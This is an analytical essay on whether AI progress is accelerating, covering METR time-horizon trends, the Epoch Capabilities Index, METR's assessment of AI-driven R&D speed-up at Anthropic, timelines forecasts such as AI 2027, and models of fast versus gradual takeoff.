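The usual explanation for the faster pace in 2024 and 2025 is the arrival of reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Reinforcement learning taught these models to work through many steps, which agents also need to do on long tasks.

Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could scale it up very quickly without spending much more overall. Suppose that it takes 1% of a company's training compute, that the total grows 3.5-fold a year, and that the company raises the share tenfold each year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 35-fold a year, or by 5.1 doublings. After two years the share reaches 100%, and this compute can then grow only as fast as the total, by 1.8 doublings a year. If each doubling of this compute multiplies time horizons by the same factor, the growth rate of horizons falls by almost two-thirds.

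*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that, because of this limit, horizons will be doubling every seven months again by about the end of 2026. The earlier gain would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons are about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months. According to the post, companies made this extra progress without increasing their compute any faster than before.

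Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, likewise observe that the gains from reasoning models came largely without larger training runs. They are more optimistic about future progress, concluding that developers probably have more clever techniques left to discover. The gains from a single technique can run out while the overall trend continues, if companies find a new technique every year or two. On the horizon chart, a series of one-off gains could look just like steady exponential growth.

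The forecast of a slowdown can be checked against Claude Mythos Preview, which reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in early April. If the doubling time had abruptly returned to seven months in January 2026, the record would have been about 9 hours by then. A gradual slowdown over the year would have put it at about 12 hours, which is too close to 16 to rule out.

The doubling time of 110 days from November doesn't settle the matter either. If that figure covers models since January 2024, most of that period came before the predicted slowdown. If the doubling time was three and a half months until the end of 2025, the average by early September 2026 would be 111 days with the gradual slowdown and 107 days without it.

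For a while, the 80% horizon seemed to show the predicted slowdown. One commenter on the post saw stagnation after GPT-4, a burst of growth while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted this description. Its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes implied a doubling time since o3 of between five and seven months, depending on how the change of task suite affected o3's horizon. Two months later, Mythos reached four hours, which brought the average doubling time since o3 back down to between 99 and 111 days.

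Mythos could have been a one-off. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that it was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. A company can't keep making increases of that size. Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index

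The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful check on the horizon data because it combines dozens of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, using data up to 1 September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index sped up when horizons did and has grown at a roughly steady rate since. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models.

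A steady 14 or 15 points a year may look slower than a horizon that doubles several times a year, but the two can describe the same progress. In METR's logistic model, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. If the index is a linear measure of that ability and k is the number of points that go with one doubling, then

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/k)

where E is a model's index score, and H₀ and E₀ are the horizon and score of some reference model. If E rises by g points a year, the horizon doubles every k/g years. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, as long as k stays the same.

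Naam's rule of thumb for the 80% horizon sets k at 5 index points per doubling. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives a somewhat lower value, 4.1, for the 50% horizon. Between those two models, the index rose from 125.8 to 150 and the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings.

| Period | Index growth per year | Doubling time if k = 4.1 | Doubling time if k = 5 | METR's doubling time |
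|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 8 points | 6.2 months | 7.5 months | about 7 months |
| Since the speed-up | 15 points | 3.3 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |

The doubling times in the table agree partly because both values of k come from comparing the index with horizons. The size of the speed-up is a better test because it doesn't depend on k. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after the change, and a fall in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months is also a 1.9-fold speed-up.

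If k, the number of index points per doubling of the horizon, shrinks as models improve, the horizon would grow superexponentially even if the index rose in a straight line. Each doubling took 4.7 index points between GPT-4 and o1, and 3.2 between o1 and GPT-5. Two values based on noisy estimates for three models don't establish a trend, but Kokotajlo's argument predicts this sort of decline, because an AI whose horizon became infinite could still have a finite index score.

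### METR's study of Anthropic

By the autumn of 2026, the strongest evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from a single company. METR studied the size of this effect at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly for data analysis.

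The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff survey results and how much code staff produced. Its main result is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

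METR, drawing also on the other evidence, judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2. If it is 1.3 times as fast, the same share would mean that AI adds only about a quarter to the old pace. The uncertainty in AI's share compounds the uncertainty in the pace, so the size of AI's contribution is known much less precisely than the 80% figure implies.

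These figures are for an index at one company, not a time horizon. If k stayed constant and Anthropic's horizons had been doubling every four months, index growth 1.9 times as fast would shorten the doubling time to 2.1 months. At that pace from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic's best internal model would have a horizon of about 180 hours by mid-October 2026, which is over a month of full-time work. The conversion is least reliable for horizons this long. The 110-day doubling time can't be used to check it either, because Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, while METR's study included unreleased ones.

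The study doesn't clearly show that the pace keeps rising. The factor of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025. If the pace had risen evenly from its old value over that year, it would now be 2.8 times the old pace. METR's best guess for October 2026 is about 2 times the old pace, which fits a fairly quick jump better than a year of continuous acceleration, although its range includes a current pace near 3 times the old one.

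Successive estimates point slightly the other way. Mowshowitz notes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 after adding newer internal models. If the pace were rising, adding newer models would raise the average in this way. But the first figure was only a minimum, and a few strong models could have the same effect. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

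The causes also seem to have changed during the year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. METR gives no percentage for late 2025, but suppose AI supplied a third of the extra speed then and the pace was 1.9 times the old one throughout. AI's contribution would have grown from 0.3 to 0.7 of the old pace, while the contribution from other factors shrank from 0.6 to 0.2. An earlier source of progress could have been fading, as the reinforcement-learning explanation predicts, while AI assistance replaced it. This is only one possibility, but it would explain how that forecast could be right about the mechanism even though growth didn't visibly slow.

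### Was Anthropic catching up?

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look fast. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times the old pace to 1.4 times. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI would add only about a third to the old pace.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's two interpretations of the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case its true acceleration is below 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so a comparison based on their scores could be misleading instead.

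Catching up is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's progress before the acceleration than for its progress in the year after October 2025. Anthropic took the record on METR's tasks in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook it in December, but Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and extended it with Mythos. Anthropic could still have been behind in other fields the index covers, such as mathematics, but it was already at or near the front in long software tasks when the acceleration began.

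OpenAI's models offer a comparison that doesn't depend on Anthropic's history. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, an index score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. That is about 16 points a year, barely above the 14 or 15 that Epoch finds for the best models across all companies since 2024. If OpenAI had improved at 1.9 times 15 points a year, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 181.

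The choice of starting point matters here too. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5, OpenAI's score rose only 7.7 points in eight months, or about 11.5 a year. Growth since GPT-5 has been about 1.4 times as fast as that, the same as METR's figure for all developers. These scores also cover only released models, and OpenAI may have better unreleased ones. OpenAI's record is therefore compatible with a modest acceleration since the summer of 2025, but it gives little support to the claim that the pace doubled across the industry.

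### Other inputs and the role of AI

Todd suggests an unusually large compute increase as an alternative explanation. METR addresses this more firmly than the other alternatives, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute did keep growing, but steady growth in compute explains only a steady pace of progress.

Compute for experiments, staff and training data could still have contributed. METR saw some data on all of these, and its 80% guess takes non-AI causes into account, but the public can't follow the calculation. METR would have expected no marked acceleration, because research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. A speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Heavy use of AI is an obvious candidate, but that inference is weaker if other plausible causes have been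 overlooked.

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff offer more direct evidence. According to The Indian Express, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

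In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on productivity. If the twelvefold productivity figure were accurate and the pace of progress had only doubled, then doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by just 21%. Such a small effect is possible if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need scarce compute. The gap between the reported productivity gain and the pace of progress could also arise because staff greatly overestimated the benefit.

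Code output is harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before. If AI-written code took four times as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase in lines would be only a twofold increase in finished work. Kwa, who works at METR, presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says colleagues there disagree.

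Nearly all of this concerns AI assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping them, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, so METR may be overestimating progress in the less well-defined parts of research.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on removed information. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data.

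Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises a report with the company's own analysis. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

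Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the part it could publish. He may be right, but METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) also reports disagreements within METR's team. The study is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders with no obvious reason to please Anthropic, which deserves more weight than the company's own claims but less than a measurement that others could repeat.

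### How strong the feedback would have to be

Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. For that to happen, each new model has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes v times as much research as the one before. Over the same doubling, better AI makes staff and compute u times as productive, and the company increases its staff and compute by a factor of G. The ratio between one doubling time and the next is then

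r = v/(u × G)

Before 2024, AI did little research, so u was about 1. Compute grew about as fast as horizons, so G was about 2 each time horizons doubled. The doubling time held steady at seven months, which means r was 1 and v was about 2. Each doubling therefore took about twice as much research as the last, though this estimate is rough and ignores growth in staff.

METR's figures suggest that u is about 1.10. If AI raised the pace at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and the horizon doubled about 5.7 times in the year, then each doubling raised research productivity by about 10%.

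With v at 2 and u at 1.10, feedback speeds up growth without making it superexponential. To keep up with the rising difficulty, the company needs its compute to grow by a factor of only 2/1.10, or 1.82, for each doubling, and compute that doubles every seven months grows that much in six. The doubling time would therefore fall from seven months to six and stay there, which can look like a step change even though the feedback loop is real. If the doubling time fell further, compute would have too little time to grow between doublings, and the next one would take longer.

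Progress would sustain itself without growth in staff or compute only if u were larger than v. The pre-2024 estimate implies that each doubling of the horizon would have to more than double research productivity. The recent pace suggests a lower threshold. If horizons can double steadily every 110 days while compute still doubles every seven months, v is about 1.43 if AI isn't helping, or about 1.57 if AI already makes research 10% more productive with each horizon doubling. Either way, a 10% gain per doubling is far too small for progress to sustain itself.

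That could change quickly if AI began to do whole research projects without people. Self-reported productivity doubled within a few months. If the horizon doubled about twice in that time, u would be near 1.4. But the polls are weak evidence, and they cover the productivity of staff rather than of the whole research process, which also needs compute for experiments. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

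Several forecasters expected AI to start speeding up its own development later, or to speed it up less. Mowshowitz recalls that ryan_greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of research once models had horizons of around six months, in early 2028. Public models were completing tasks about a working week long when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already doubled. If METR is right about both the size of the speed-up and its cause, AI can speed up research long before it can carry out a months-long project alone.

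Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold.

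## What would each shape imply for the speed of takeoff?

The shape of the horizon curve first affects when AI would reach a given horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, exponential growth would produce a one-year horizon in 28 months, in August 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), it would take about 21 months, until the end of 2027. If each takes 20% less (r = 0.8), it would take about 16 months, until the summer of 2027.

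### How long a horizon does AI research require?

These dates matter for takeoff only if AI needs a one-year horizon to take over AI research, and nobody knows how long a horizon it needs. The table shows how many months it would take to get from a 16-hour horizon to each of four possible requirements, the longest of which is Moss's 125 working years.

| Required horizon | Exponential | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 |
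|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| One year | 28 | 21 | 16 |
| Ten years | 41 | 26 | 18 |
| 125 years | 56 | 31 | 19 |

The shape of growth changes the date by only three months if research requires a one-month horizon, but by three years if it requires a 125-year horizon. The required horizon matters most under exponential growth, where raising it from one month to 125 years delays the date by three and a half years. With r = 0.8, the same change delays the date by less than nine months, so someone who expects strong acceleration hardly needs to know the required horizon to estimate the date.

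The starting value is also uncertain because it depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of growth and a factor of three to about six. Redwood also thinks the gap on internal tasks isn't growing rapidly, which conflicts with Naam's reading of OpenAI's records.

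### AI 2027 against the measurements

AI 2027 is the best-known scenario with an accelerating horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's contributors, agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

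The scenario's horizon chart showed a superexponential curve, but the forecast behind it also gave some weight to exponential growth. The authors had mostly finished writing before METR published its chart, and they said it had not influenced their dates. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that if the horizon trend was already accelerating, this would be clear by the summer, and he would expect AGI sooner.

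In August, GPT-5's 80% horizon fell short of the scenario's curve, which projected four hours by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI that month was the end of 2029, compared with 2028 in February.

Much of the shortfall later disappeared. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the four hours the scenario predicted for the end of the year, but Mythos reached four hours in early April 2026, only 14 weeks late. From the scenario's publication in April 2025, AI took about 12 months to make the progress the scenario predicted in nine, so progress ran at about three-quarters of the predicted speed. This comparison makes the scenario look somewhat more accurate than it was, because METR changed its task suite between the two measurements and because an accelerating curve would have risen well past four hours during those 14 weeks.

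The AI Futures Project averaged many measures in August 2026 and got a similar figure, with real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But the measures differ greatly. Second Thoughts points out that in an earlier grading, which gave 65% overall, AI's speed-up of research (the "uplift") was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Uplift matters more for takeoff than either, although the forecasters attribute part of the gap to having since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

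### From horizons to other measures

A forecast from the r = 0.9 curve that Kokotajlo proposed depends almost entirely on r and the current doubling time, and very little on what AI can already do. If the first doubling takes four months, an AI with a 16-hour horizon reaches a 125-year horizon in 31 months. An AI with a one-minute horizon and the same first doubling time takes 37 months, only six more. Under exponential growth, it would take 40 months more.

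The AI 2027 forecasting model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes and unknown factors. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

The project's newer AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The paper objects that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether horizons grow superexponentially, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

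Changes to the required horizon have also shifted the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had switched to a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Under exponential growth, that cut alone moves the date up by almost seven months.

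By August, the AI Futures Project regarded the horizon as a weak basis for forecasts, because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder and people disagreed so much about superexponential growth. It added two measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

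This measure has its own weakness, because it depends on an uncertain current value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting there, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030. Horizons, revenue and uplift nevertheless gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

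### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's study of Anthropic prompted a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

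The table shows their main estimates for the superhuman researcher. Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of AI's help | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
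| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's study | February 2027 |

None of the four extrapolations uses time horizons, so evidence that horizons are growing exponentially would not refute them. But they share other sources, mainly METR's study and Anthropic's reports, so an error in one of these could affect several rows.

The February date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, the forecasters' reading of METR's study. Even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November, so the filter keeps only a few, unusually fast futures. If the model gave the speed-up such a low probability because its structure is wrong, these futures may poorly predict what comes next. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in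 May, the predicted dates became later.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

### What happens after automation

An early date for automated research does not by itself imply a fast takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes that date from whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

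METR's study made him much more confident in the link from capability to labour, because AI seems to have supplied a lot of extra labour for a modest rise in benchmark scores. He changed his mind less about the link from labour to total effort. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but compute for experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He became slightly more optimistic about the link from effort to capability, because some recent progress seems to have come from research being easier than expected. Overall, he thinks the loop could still turn out either way.

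A limit of this kind would not necessarily make takeoff gradual. If automation made research five times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, ten years of progress at the old rate would take two years. With a limit of 1.5 times, the same progress would take almost seven years.

The AI Futures Project also made takeoff somewhat slower in its August model by accounting for training runs, since a company usually has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Halstead allowed for further delays from steps that must happen one after another. He gave a 25% probability that at least six months must pass between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

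### Four combinations

The most familiar combination is exponential horizons with a gradual takeoff. In this scenario, AI takes over longer tasks at a steady rate, but each improvement in AI requires more research than the last, and growth in compute slows. Companies hand coding to AI first and keep people in charge of research directions. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and AI speeds up only the rest, the project can run at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

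A fast takeoff can also follow steady horizon growth. Suppose people still do a share p of the research, AI does the rest instantly, and nothing else limits the work. Research then moves 1/p times as fast. If each doubling of the horizon halves p, four doublings make research 16 times as fast, and most of that gain comes from the last two. Early on, the gain might only offset the rising difficulty of research, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The chart would bend only once takeoff was under way, and by then METR might not have tasks long enough to detect the bend.

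Takeoff could still be gradual with superexponential horizons if the acceleration is limited to work with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning might produce agents that can write a year's worth of code but choose experiments badly. AI research would then be limited by good judgement or compute for experiments, and more code would add little. The trend could also bend upward because of a temporary increase in spending on training, which would bring some milestones forward without starting a feedback loop.

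When superexponential horizons come with a fast takeoff, as in AI 2027, the same feedback loop can cause both. With r = 0.8, the horizon goes from one year to 125 years in just over three months. By then the required horizon barely matters, and takeoff can go only as fast as companies can train and test new models.

### A model with horizon growth as an input

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. He calls this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

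In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly replace one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

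efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = a × s × growth of horizon / ((1 − ε) × growth of research staff)

Here s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute, and ε measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. The number a describes how research work is spread over task lengths. At Tadepalli's value of a = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work people still do.

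Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and staff at 0.86, so efficiency returns are 1.07. Horizons grow at 1.93 a year, equivalent to METR's doubling time of 131 days. With s at 0.46 and ε at 0.61, capability returns are about 3.45. Efficiency returns are therefore the tighter constraint, and they are only just above the threshold.

The horizon's doubling time makes little difference to this result. Capability returns would be 2.3 with a doubling time of 196 days and 5.1 with one of 89 days, but efficiency returns would be 1.07 in both cases. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 420 days before capability became the tighter constraint. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Uncertainty about efficiency progress explained 45% of the variation in whether an explosion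 occurred, while uncertainty about horizon growth explained almost none.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. An explosion in his sense could also begin slowly. With the lower ratio at 1.07, the growth rate eventually rises by only about 5% for each doubling of cumulative research, so crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a takeoff within months.

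The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also treats AI with better research taste than any person as merely more efficient, which could understate the chance of an explosion. The estimate of *a* comes from 96 METR tasks that METR didn't choose to match the mix of work in an AI company. But even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for *a*, 0.52, capability returns would be about 1.4, still above efficiency returns.

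A more serious limitation for interpreting a bend is that the simulations vary horizon growth and efficiency independently, although one discovery could improve both. A bend caused by such discoveries would also suggest faster efficiency progress, so it would be evidence for an explosion after all.

### The gradualist reading

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. On this view, longer horizons on benchmarks would affect the economy slowly, because developers still have to turn the ability into reliable products and organisations have to change how they work.

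Inside AI companies, the best support for this view comes from work without clear answers. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply. AI must also be good at that kind of decision before it can run research without people. Agents' failures on METR's judgement tasks are therefore more relevant to takeoff than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks that a program can score.

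The software market shows how slowly buyers can react. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of US investment rose even as time horizons grew rapidly. Tracked installations of commercial software also grew. But 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Habits can change quickly once an alternative exists. By September 2026, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, had fallen 99.1% from its 2022 level, although the decline began years before ChatGPT.

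Slow adoption elsewhere limits AI's effect on the economy more than it limits takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, gradualists have to accept that AI can have a large effect inside at least one company. But a single doubling is compatible with a gradual takeoff, since ten years of progress at the old pace would still take five years. Mother Jones reports that a sceptic of intelligence explosions found METR's redacted study "missing too much" to be convincing.

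### How far should a bend move a forecast?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a bend should change someone's beliefs. The table gives illustrative probabilities that one person might assign to the four combinations before seeing any evidence of a bend.

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizons | 52.5% | 10% |
| Superexponential horizons | 22.5% | 15% |

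Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance. They expect superexponential horizons in 60% of futures with a fast takeoff and in 30% of those with a gradual one. The ratio of these percentages, called the likelihood ratio, is 2. If they became certain that horizons were superexponential, the odds of a fast takeoff would double from 1:3 to 2:3, and its probability would rise to 40%. Someone who started at 75% and used the same likelihood ratio would rise to 86%, so the two would still disagree substantially.

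Measurements would provide weaker evidence than knowing the shape for certain. With two years of data and typical errors, a statistical test has a 57% chance of detecting a bend with r = 0.9 and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test would be positive in 36% of fast-takeoff futures (0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.05) and 21% of gradual ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.8, so a positive result should move the person who started at 25% to 37%. If changes to the task suite raised the false alarm rate to 20%, they should move only to 31%. If the false alarm rate stayed at 5% and the test found no bend, their estimate should fall to 21%.

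Evidence about the cause could justify a much larger change. Suppose the bend appeared on a fixed set of tasks, while staff and compute grew at their usual rates and AI did a rising share of the research. If the person thought this combination had a 40% chance of appearing before a fast takeoff and a 5% chance before a gradual one, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and their estimate for a fast takeoff would rise from 25% to 73%.
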